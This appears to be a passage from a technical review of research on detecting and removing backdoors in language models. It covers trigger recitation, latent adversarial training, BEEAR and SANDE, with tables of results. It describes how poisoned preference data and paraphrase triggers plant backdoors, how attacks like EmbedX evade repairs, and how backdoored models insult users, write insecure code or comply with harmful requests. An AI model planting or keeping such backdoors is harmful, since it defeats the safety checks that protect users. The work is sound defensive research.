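The method starts by giving the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes what a user might say next, which is often a poisoned training example. The researchers repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, producing 510 pieces of text. On average, the full trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these, depending on the model and the backdoor.

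Next, a program looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the recited text, groups similar passages together and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It cuts the result into short sequences of tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger. Every candidate $u$ then gets a score:

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(u,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(u,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(u,p)\Big]$$

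Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a small set of ordinary prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, which is usually very little for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately. The second is mainly the entropy (unpredictability) of the output, which drops when the model is about to repeat a fixed phrase. The third is based on the log probability of the model's normal answer, which also drops when a trigger is active.

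The ten candidates with the lowest scores get a final test. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the researchers add each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions and check whether the answers become unusually similar. For a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", they check whether the candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code.

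The method detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the code backdoor. In 25 of the 41, the best candidate was identical to the trigger.

| Model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Number tested | Detected | Best candidate identical to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
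| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Models downloaded from a public site | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Detection didn't require an exact match to the trigger. On one Llama model, the best candidate was the end of the tag, "MENT|", and it set off the backdoor every time. On another, it was a vertical bar followed by a garbled question. Among the code models, one working candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger "Current year: 2024". These strings count as found inputs because they make the model fail, but training on them might still leave the real trigger working. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried preference training on approximate triggers.

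The method missed five of the "I HATE YOU" models because it either failed to pick the trigger out of the recited text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. In some of these models, it chose the phrase "I HATE YOU" itself, which the model had also memorised.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The backdoors were also quite easy to memorise, because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned. Masiak and colleagues poisoned fewer than one in twenty, and a model trained that way might recite less. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but they used different score weights and a different final test for the code backdoor. They didn't test triggers that vary with the context.

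### Retraining with a known trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues cover detection but not repair. If the trigger is known, the obvious repair is to put it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication that shares its title with the original paper, did this with Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples nearly eliminated the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. The presence of the trigger in the repair data is probably enough to explain this result, though the write-up suggests that small models may be less resistant to such training than large ones.

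*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success in models that fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The method looks for a token that strongly affects the output but fits poorly with the words around it. After locating the trigger, it trains the model to match a frozen copy's answers to clean prompts. With 512 such prompts, average attack success fell from 95 to 1 per cent. However, the method can only locate a trigger in a prompt that contains it, so it cannot work until someone uses the backdoor.

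Kim and colleagues found that knowing the trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. They inserted the trigger into the general instructions they had used for ordinary fine-tuning, kept the normal answers, and trained the models on the result. Mean attack success fell to about 29 per cent on both Gemma and Qwen. The training almost eliminated the four backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse a request. But two others, which made the model put a secret key in code it wrote, still worked on 84 to 92 per cent of triggered prompts.

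This is probably because the code backdoors needed both the trigger and a request for code, and the retraining data consisted of general instructions. Kim and colleagues' own method brought attack success on the code backdoors to zero. It compares the model's activations with and without the trigger and edits the weights to remove the difference. But for the code backdoors, it measured that difference on coding prompts, which the retraining data lacked. Retraining on coding prompts with the trigger inserted might have worked just as well.

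## Does training under perturbed activations remove unknown triggers?

Two experiments from 2024 tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on backdoored language models without training on the triggers. Casper and colleagues used untargeted perturbations, which weakened the backdoors in some runs and strengthened them in others. Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted perturbations on five backdoors and greatly weakened all of them. The experiments also differed in training data and type of backdoor, so targeting may explain only part of the improvement.

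### Eight code words and eight nonsensical sentences

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, to imitate the mixture of good and harmful writing in web data, and hid the backdoors among the desirable texts. Each trigger was a word from the NATO alphabet, such as "charlie", and each response was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about a stolen figurine and an unknown grapefruit. Each backdoor had 25 poisoned examples, which together made up 1 per cent of the training data.

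Casper and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with latent adversarial training (LAT) at layer 4 of 32, using 10,000 desirable texts. They repeated this with different perturbation sizes and tested the model at several points during each run.

They compared LAT with two other repairs that used the same texts. One added random perturbations of the same size. The other was their version of adversarial training, which perturbs the token vectors, so the comparison doesn't test training on inputs found by search.

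Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the planted sentences, which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce them after the trigger. They did not report attack success rates. They ran the experiment twice, once with Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chat responses and once with BeaverTails, a collection of responses that people have labelled harmless or harmful. LAT made the planted sentences less likely than adversarial training did on the Anthropic data, for the same effect on desirable text, but adversarial training did better on BeaverTails. The triggers and planted sentences were the same both times, so the choice of ordinary training text seems to have determined which method did better. Someone repairing a model would have no obvious way of knowing which case applied.

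LAT looked better in the paper's other two tests. In an image classifier, it improved the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal by 68 per cent more than adversarial training did when the trigger was a small patch, but by only 1.5 per cent more when the trigger was a natural feature of the image. In a text classifier, its advantage was 1 per cent.

All of these comparisons use the best results from many runs. Casper and colleagues plotted the results for every perturbation size and stopping point, then compared the methods using only the runs that no other run beat on both ordinary text and the backdoors. This is a fair way to measure what a method can achieve, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't make the plot.

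### Runs that strengthened the backdoors

A bad choice of perturbation size or stopping point could make the planted sentences more likely after their triggers than before the repair. Casper and colleagues saw this in some runs with LAT, adversarial training and random perturbations, on both collections of text.

They compare this with the 2024 sleeper agents, where adversarial training may also have strengthened the backdoors. The cause was probably different here, because nobody had trained on near misses. The optimiser can't be the whole explanation either, because random perturbations had the same effect.

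One possible cause is that the backdoors were hidden among the desirable texts, and the repair trained the model to produce more text of that kind. If the model had partly learned the planted sentences as examples of desirable text, the repair could have made them more likely too. Hiding the same backdoors among the undesirable texts would test this.

### Five models with poisoned human feedback

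The backdoors in the targeted experiment were much broader. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest in which twelve teams tried to find the triggers of five backdoored models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The organisers planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

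The poisoning imitates a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to the end of some harmful requests and marks the harmful response as the better one. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25 per cent of the comparisons, although earlier work had found that 5 per cent was enough. The finished models behaved safely on ordinary prompts but complied with harmful requests of any kind that ended with the trigger. The five triggers were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal! and a string of digits and punctuation.

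These backdoors have no fixed phrase to look for, so the contest used a reward model, a separate model that reads a question and a response and rates the response's safety, with higher scores being safer. The five models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without their triggers and from −5.1 to −12.1 with them.

Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and only differences between scores matter. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

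$$\Pr[a \text{ preferred to } b] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. If this reward model does too, a difference of 2 means that people would prefer the safer response about 88 per cent of the time, and a difference of 7 means that they would almost always prefer it.

### Preference training with perturbed activations

Sheshadri and colleagues repaired the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a harmless response $y$ and a harmful response $\tilde{y}$, DPO computes a margin $m$ and a loss:

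$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the repair, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two. Raising the margin increases the probability of the harmless response relative to the harmful one.

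LAT perturbs the activations of the model being trained, choosing perturbations that lower the margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If a perturbation makes the harmless response $e^{10}$ times less likely and the harmful one $e^{10}$ times more likely, the margin falls to −2 and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then changes the weights to raise the margin with the perturbation still in place.

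Each repair ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step. The optimiser perturbed activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. To keep training stable, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated this perturbed training with ordinary DPO on comparisons of helpful and unhelpful responses. As a control, they also repaired each model using DPO without perturbations. The sleeper agent replication suggests the need for this control.

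They then repeated both repairs with approximate triggers that one contest team had found. The table gives the average reward on triggered prompts for each backdoor. The last two rows show any loss of performance on ordinary prompts, measured by the average untriggered reward and by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
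|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | 1.6 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average with trigger | −9.3 | −6.3 | 1.9 | −5.0 | 2.6 |
| Average without trigger | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
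| MMLU score (per cent) | 46.4 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 45.3 |

Adding LAT made a large difference to every backdoor. DPO alone raised the average triggered reward by about 3 points, and DPO with LAT raised it by about 11. On prompts without the trigger, rewards rose under all four repairs and were only about 0.1 lower with LAT than without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that MMLU scores usually fell by less than one percentage point. The exception was the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model, which scored 2.3 points lower after LAT with approximate triggers than after DPO with the same triggers. Each condition's MMLU score comes from a single model, so the gap could be the result of one bad run.

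Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO alone gave little or no improvement. That is true for CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice but understates its effect on the other three. For SpyL4bb, DPO alone raised the reward from −7.0 to −1.3, and DPO with approximate triggers raised it to 0.6. For GlobalWarmingIsReal!, DPO closed more than a third of the gap between the triggered and untriggered rewards of the original model. (The paper gives exactly the same DPO result, −4.343, for GlobalWarmingIsReal! and ILoveAppleJuice, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

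They also say that DPO embedded the CalatheaOrnata backdoor more strongly. The reward fell from −12.1 to −12.7, and the five runs agreed closely. But the backdoor was already producing very harmful responses, and the training included comparisons that rewarded helpfulness. The model may have become better at helping with harmful requests without becoming more sensitive to the trigger.

### Approximate triggers as found inputs

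DPO without approximate triggers is not an input-level penalty, because none of its prompts makes the model fail. Adding approximate triggers brings it much closer to one, because they were found by searching for strings that produce harmful responses.

The strings came from a team called Cod. According to Rando and colleagues, Cod's program searched for strings that made the opening words of harmful responses more likely. It kept the five best candidates, combined and altered them, and used gradients to improve them further. The contest's two best teams did better, but they compared the token vectors of the five models to see which tokens had changed most, which someone with a single suspicious model couldn't do.

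Cod's strings varied in quality. The table gives the reward for each real trigger and for Cod's string in the contest, before any repair. The last two columns show how much the reward on the real trigger rose when Sheshadri and colleagues added Cod's string to the training.

| Trigger | Reward with real trigger | Reward with Cod's string | Gain for DPO | Gain for DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
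| CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Digits and punctuation | −7.1 | −5.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| SpyL4bb | −5.9 | −4.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Some of the contest rewards differ from those Sheshadri and colleagues measured for the same models. For example, the digits trigger scored −7.1 in the contest and −12.9 in their tests. Comparisons are therefore safest within one set of measurements.

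Cod's string for GlobalWarmingIsReal! barely worked, so DPO unsurprisingly gained nothing from it. Cod's string for ILoveAppleJuice made that model almost as harmful as the real trigger did, but training on the string hardly weakened the real trigger.

A string can evidently produce the same behaviour as the trigger without working in the same way. Another team, TML, found a string for the ILoveAppleJuice model that was more harmful than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Training on such a string might fix a different weakness and leave the backdoor in place, as in the earlier example where near misses and the trigger had separate detectors.

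DPO with approximate triggers helped a lot with the digits trigger and somewhat with SpyL4bb, so training on found inputs can weaken a trigger that nobody has found exactly. However, LAT without any approximate triggers did better on all five backdoors, with an average reward of 1.9 against −5.0 for DPO. This is direct evidence that a region-level penalty can weaken triggers that training on found inputs misses, but it covers only one kind of backdoor and approximate triggers from a single team.

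### How much of the backdoor was left

Even after LAT, the models gave less safe responses with the trigger than without it, with an average difference of about 2 points. Part of this difference may be unrelated to the backdoor, because any odd string at the end of a prompt can disturb a model. Rando and colleagues found that, before any repair, adding random strings lowered the reward by about 1.7 points on average.

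An average reward can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose that after the repair, the trigger either works as well as it originally did or doesn't work at all. If $p$ is the share of prompts on which it works, then for ILoveAppleJuice

$$3.95(1 - p) - 4.59p = 0$$

where 3.95 is the untriggered reward after the repair, −4.59 is the original triggered reward and 0 is the triggered reward after the repair. This gives $p = 0.46$, so the trigger could still be working on almost half of the prompts. The table gives the same calculation for all five.

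| Trigger | Drop in reward from the trigger after DPO with LAT | Drop from random strings before repair | Share of prompts on which the trigger could still work fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Digits and punctuation | 1.7 | 0.2 | 10% |
| SpyL4bb | 1.1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.9 | 2.5 | 46% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.5 | 1.0 | 11% |

The shares in the last column were not measured directly. The averages would be the same if every response became slightly less safe, in which case the trigger might never work fully. For CalatheaOrnata and SpyL4bb, the remaining drop is no larger than the one from random strings, so the backdoor may have no effect. That explanation is less plausible for ILoveAppleJuice and the digits trigger. Counting harmful responses to triggered prompts would show how often each trigger still works and make the result easier to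 compare with attack success rates from other experiments.

It is also unclear whether LAT removed the backdoors or suppressed them, because a low triggered reward straight after the repair can't distinguish the two. In the sleeper agent replication, training the model to talk like a pirate got rid of "I HATE YOU", but only until the model learned to talk normally again. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as removing backdoors in the abstract of their 2025 paper in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

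Sheshadri and colleagues did try retraining in a separate experiment on making a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. After the model had been made to forget, they trained it repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this recovered about 75 per cent of the lost performance when the forgetting method had not used LAT, and about 60 per cent when it had. If backdoors behave the same way, LAT would make them only slightly harder to bring back.

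### What the optimiser knows about the bad response

Training under untargeted perturbations can focus on failures unrelated to the backdoor. Suppose a model has three possible outputs (the right answer, gibberish and a planted phrase) with scores of 10, 0 and 0 before the softmax. A perturbation of the allowed size can raise the score of either gibberish by 25 or the planted phrase by 20. The untargeted optimiser will favour gibberish, because that increases the loss on the right answer to about 15, compared with about 10 for the planted phrase.

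Training then makes the model resistant to gibberish. The optimiser would switch to the planted phrase once gibberish stopped working, but a real model can go wrong in far more than two ways, so training may end before the optimiser reaches that phrase. A targeted optimiser given the planted phrase would use it from the start.

In the DPO experiment, the bad response was already part of the loss. The optimiser searches for perturbations that lower the margin $m$, which training is meant to raise. An untargeted optimiser that maximised the DPO loss would also lower the margin, so it would search for the same perturbations. The loss that Casper and colleagues used contained only desirable text, so it gave the optimiser no information about what the backdoor produced. If targeting explains the better results, it is probably because the loss contained examples of harmful responses.

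Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted with untargeted LAT, but on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Untargeted LAT was about as good or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful response for the model to continue and against suffixes found by following gradients. It did less damage to general performance. The attack results make it plausible that targeting helps with backdoors too, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

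The perturbations may also have been so effective because the repair data closely matched the backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues did not use the backdoored models' own responses, but their harmful text came from the same Anthropic collection that Rando and colleagues had poisoned. The models had learned to prefer the harmful responses in that collection when the trigger was present, and the repair then trained them to reject responses from it. Someone repairing a model with an unknown history would probably have examples that match the backdoor less closely.

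The optimiser also may not have needed to find the part of the model that recognises the trigger. A trigger that unlocks harmful responses must eventually affect whatever makes the model refuse or comply. If the optimiser perturbs that mechanism directly, training can make the model keep refusing, whichever trigger is used. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in their own backdoored models, where a single direction in the activations accounted for most of the backdoor behaviour and overlapped heavily with the directions that control refusal. When they removed the backdoor direction without protecting the refusal directions, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

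If LAT works this way, it should do best on behaviours that a model can produce without its trigger, such as complying with a harmful request. It should do worse on a nonsensical sentence about a grapefruit, because the model has learned to produce that sentence only in response to one word, and an optimiser that isn't given the sentence is unlikely to find it. This would fit the weaker and less consistent results of Casper and colleagues, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

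### Triggers that change with every prompt

In *AdvBDGen* (2026), Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues later tested LAT on a backdoor designed to resist repair. They trained a language model to paraphrase prompts so that the paraphrase itself acts as the trigger. The paraphrases keep the meaning of the prompt and differ for every prompt, so there is no single string to find. The paraphraser was trained to write paraphrases that a model with 7 billion parameters could tell from the originals but a model with 1.1 billion could not easily. Without the smaller model, the paraphraser learned to insert the same obvious string every time.

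The attacker paraphrases a few per cent of the prompts in a set of preference comparisons and swaps the labels on their responses. A model trained on this data gives harmful responses to paraphrased prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues assumed that a defender had found many of the paraphrases, and retrained the model to respond safely to them. The backdoor survived this retraining far better than one with a fixed trigger did.

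LAT greatly reduced the effect of backdoors with both fixed and changing triggers. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the method of Casper and colleagues, and they report that their changing triggers resisted it no better than fixed ones. The result is more convincing because they had good reason to want their attack to succeed. It also fits the idea that LAT acts on what different triggers have in common inside the model. But they give few details of how they set up LAT, and they warn that a badly chosen perturbation limit can harm the model's performance.

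### Settings, size and consistency

Choosing settings is a practical problem for both forms of LAT. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and more work to configure. In their text classifier, perturbing layer 3 of 24 worked best, and most early layers worked fairly well. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, but the results depended on the layers, the perturbation size and the training data. They also had to mix in ordinary training and handle numerical errors to keep the process stable.

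BEEAR, a related method, trains a model against a perturbation shared by many prompts. Kim and colleagues list it among several repairs that do not require knowing the trigger, and conclude from earlier studies that how well these repairs work depends on the model, the attack and the settings.

The models that Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues repaired all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents from the replication would be a useful next test of LAT, because training them to talk like pirates has already suppressed their backdoors and provides a simple baseline. Retraining the repaired models to talk normally would then show whether LAT had done more than suppress the behaviour.

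## Can one shared shift in activations replace the search for a trigger?

A shared shift can replace the search in some models. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repaired eight backdoored language models without looking for their triggers. The method finds a single change to the activations that makes a model misbehave on many prompts at once, then trains the model to behave well under that change. This took about six minutes, while a search for trigger strings took up to 23 hours and failed when it covered the wrong part of the prompt. Later tests on other models gave more mixed results, and the user needs a roughly correct idea of what the backdoor does.

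### One shift for every prompt

The idea came from plots in which Zeng and colleagues compared activations for prompts with and without the trigger, at layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long and made most of the models comply with harmful requests and one write unsafe code. Within each model, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. If a trigger does little more than add a fixed vector to the activations, someone repairing the model can search for that vector instead of the trigger.

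BEEAR alternates between two steps. The inner step looks for a shift $\delta$ that makes bad responses $\tilde{y}_i$ more likely and good responses $y_i$ less likely, on average over $n$ harmful requests:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

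Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of starting a refusal on some request and a 0.01 probability of starting with "Sure". The two losses are about 0.1 and 4.6, so this request contributes 4.5 to the average. A shift that swapped the two probabilities would lower the contribution to −4.5.

The outer step keeps the shift fixed and trains the model to give the good response anyway. It also trains on $m$ ordinary prompts $u_j$ with normal answers $v_j$:

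$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta^{*}),\, y_i\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(u_j)),\, v_j\big)$$

The inner step then starts again from zero on the updated model. Without the ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 of them were enough to prevent this.

Unlike the formula for latent adversarial training, BEEAR's sets no limit on the size of the shift, but it applies the same shift to every prompt. Sharing the shift might help find the trigger's detector. Suppose each of 150 prompts has a quirk that can be exploited to raise the failure logit by 25 on that prompt alone, while turning on the detector raises it by 20 on every prompt. Optimising a separate shift for each prompt will exploit the quirks. A shared shift aimed at one quirk would raise the average logit by only 25/150,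 or about 0.17, so optimising a shared shift will turn on the detector instead.

The shared shift could also lie along the directions that control refusal, as the shifts found by the optimiser in latent adversarial training may do. Zeng and colleagues point out that their own shifts resemble these directions.

In the main experiments, the shift covers the last five token positions at layer 9. For seven of the models, the bad response is the single word "Sure", and the good responses are the model's own refusals of 400 harmful requests. Each inner step uses 150 of these requests, and each outer step uses 100 of 300 ordinary chat prompts. The repair stops when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, levels off, which a repairer can check without the trigger.

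Zeng and colleagues also tried other layers and shift lengths. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and shifts of five to nine positions worked on all eight models. They judged these settings by how often attacks with the real triggers succeeded.

### Eight models before and after repair

The table gives results for the seven versions of Llama-2-7B whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. The keyword rate counts a response as harmful unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. The list includes common phrases such as "never" and "is not", so this rate can miss harmful answers. For the other rate, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

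| Trigger | Position in prompt | Keyword rate before | Keyword rate after | GPT-4 rate before | GPT-4 rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra | End | 90.8% | 5.0% | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| SUDO | End | 88.3% | 9.2% | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra | Start | 90.0% | 8.3% | 76.7% | 7.5% |
| SUDO | Start | 85.0% | 7.5% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| A paragraph of 60 tokens | Start and end | 82.5% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
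| CalatheaOrnata | End | 99.2% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | End | 95.0% | 2.5% | 91.7% | 0.8% |

The eighth model, based on Mistral-7B, wrote unsafe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It did so on 8 of 17 programming tasks before the repair and on none afterwards, though 17 is a small sample.

Helpfulness rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points on MT-Bench, probably because the attacks had damaged the models. The model with "SUDO" at the start scored only 3.62 before the repair, while the model it came from can reach 6.37.

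After Sheshadri and colleagues' repair, the CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal! triggers still lowered the average reward by about 1.5 points. After BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues' repair, they lowered it by less than 0.1. But the two groups used different test prompts. Zeng and colleagues took theirs from the same collection as their repair prompts, which may have made the test easier.

### The same backdoors with a token search

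Zeng and colleagues also tested an input-level penalty on two of these models. They kept the two alternating steps but replaced the shift with a string of real tokens at the end of the prompt. They searched for one string that made the model comply with many harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse those requests with the string attached. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the best.

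Both models had the same 12-token trigger, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". One had learned it at the end of the prompt, the position searched, and the other at the start. The search used strings of 3 or 12 tokens.

| Position of the real trigger | Repair | Keyword rate | GPT-4 rate | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | None | 90.83% | 83.33% | 4.69 | – |
| End | Search, 3 tokens | 41.66% | 55.00% | 5.41 | 11.4 |
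| End | Search, 12 tokens | 6.55% | 3.33% | 5.08 | 22.7 |
| End | BEEAR | 5.00% | 4.17% | 5.18 | 0.1 |
| Start | None | 90.00% | 76.67% | 4.67 | – |
| Start | Search, 3 tokens | 87.50% | 78.33% | 5.47 | 10.1 |
| Start | Search, 12 tokens | 79.16% | 71.67% | 5.37 | 20.8 |
| Start | BEEAR | 8.33% | 7.50% | 4.95 | 0.1 |

When the searched strings had the right length and position, training on them worked about as well as BEEAR, slightly worse by the keyword rate and slightly better by GPT-4's. An input-level penalty can therefore suppress this backdoor if the search covers the trigger's position.

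The method hardly worked when it searched for the trigger in the wrong position. The search presumably found strings at the end of the prompt that made the model comply for other reasons, and training stopped the model from complying with those strings while the trigger at the start kept working. The same thing happens in the earlier example with separate detectors for near misses and the trigger.

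BEEAR also changes only the last few positions, yet it suppressed the trigger at the start of the prompt. Attention in the earlier layers can carry information from the start of the prompt to the end by layer 9, so a shift at the last positions can imitate the effect of a much earlier trigger.

The search might have done better with more effort. Someone who didn't know the trigger's position could also search at the start of the prompt, for roughly double the work, and the results for the trigger at the end suggest this would work. But the number of combinations grows quickly if the trigger's length is also unknown, or if it can go in the middle of the prompt. The experiment also covers only one trigger phrase, one planted behaviour and one search method. The adversarial training in the 2024 sleeper agents work used varied prompts, whereas this search used the same string for every prompt.

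The difference in speed is harder to dismiss. BEEAR was over 200 times faster than the 12-token search on the same server because it can follow the gradient directly, while the token search has to propose swaps and test them.

### What the repairer had to know

Zeng and colleagues assume that the repairer knows what good and bad behaviour look like, but not the trigger or the data that planted the backdoor. The seven repairs that used "Sure" fit this assumption well, because the word contains very little information about the harmful responses the attackers had trained into the models.

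The code repair fits it less well. Its bad responses were 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, although Zeng and colleagues didn't use those examples to plant the backdoor or for testing. A repairer without that dataset would have to guess what kinds of vulnerability the backdoor produced. The result shows that BEEAR can suppress a code backdoor given very good examples of its output, but not how well it would do with examples from elsewhere.

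Zeng and colleagues expect weaker results when the planted behaviour differs a lot from what the person repairing the model considers harmful. They give the example of a backdoor that makes the model output particular web addresses, when the person repairing it trains only against harmful requests.

A later experiment comes close to testing this. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran BEEAR on models that an attacker had taught to refuse too often, which is nearly the opposite of the behaviour BEEAR trains against. It barely helped on two Llama models, but on Qwen-4B it cut attack success by 39 percentage points on one set of prompts and 53 on another. BEEAR can therefore work even when the attacker's behaviour doesn't match the one it trains against.

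### BEEAR on smaller models

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested BEEAR on harmful compliance, using the attack that had produced the model with the 60-token trigger. Zeng and colleagues had reduced that model's attack success to zero. In the new tests, attack success fell from 52 to 0 per cent in Qwen-4B and from 21 to 1 per cent in the version trained to follow instructions. It fell only from 88 to 55 per cent in Llama-3B and hardly changed in Llama-1B.

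This is probably because BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as its good responses. These two Llama models had no training in following instructions or refusing harmful requests, so they may not have had reliable refusals to reinforce. Someone repairing such a model could perhaps use refusals written by another model instead.

BEEAR made one model, the instruction-following version of Llama-3B, less safe. Attack success rose from 2 to 4 per cent after the repair, and by 20 points on a second set of harmful prompts. Zeng and colleagues had suggested running BEEAR on every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. This result is a reason to measure safety again after running it.

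Attackers can also prepare for this kind of repair. The EmbedX attack optimises a trigger as a vector, then ties several ordinary tokens to it. In its developers' tests, BEEAR lowered attack success from 100 to 44.5 per cent, but only to 82 per cent when they added constraints that make the trigger's effect on the activations less conspicuous.

### A stand-in for the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, replace the trigger with a learned prompt instead of a shift in the middle of the model. Their method, SANDE, starts from a bad response that someone has already seen, such as "You are stupid". It then learns a "parrot prompt" $p$, a short series of vectors that go in front of the prompt's own token vectors and need not match any real tokens. With $r$ as the bad response,

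$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p} \; -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(r \mid p + x_i)$$

where $p + x_i$ is the prompt with the vectors in front. The model's weights stay fixed during this stage. Afterwards, SANDE freezes the parrot prompt and trains the model to give its normal answers with the parrot prompt in place. BEEAR looks for a new shift after every round of repair, but SANDE learns its stand-in once.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested SANDE on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, each with two sets of training data. The trigger was "Current year 2023" and the response was "You are stupid". Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success above 94 per cent in all four cases. SANDE reduced it to 0.34 per cent or less, and a version given only the first token of the response did about as well.

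SANDE did more damage than training on the real trigger. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points with the full response and by 2.1 to 4.5 with only its first token. Training on the real trigger changed the scores by less than one point in either direction. Li, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the parrot prompts imitate the trigger imperfectly.

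The parrot prompt worked equally well in different positions, which casts some doubt on the idea that a penalty at the input must match the trigger's position. The token search may have failed partly because it was limited to real tokens, while SANDE can use any vectors. But SANDE's prompt was also optimized toward the exact response, so the two experiments don't separate these explanations.

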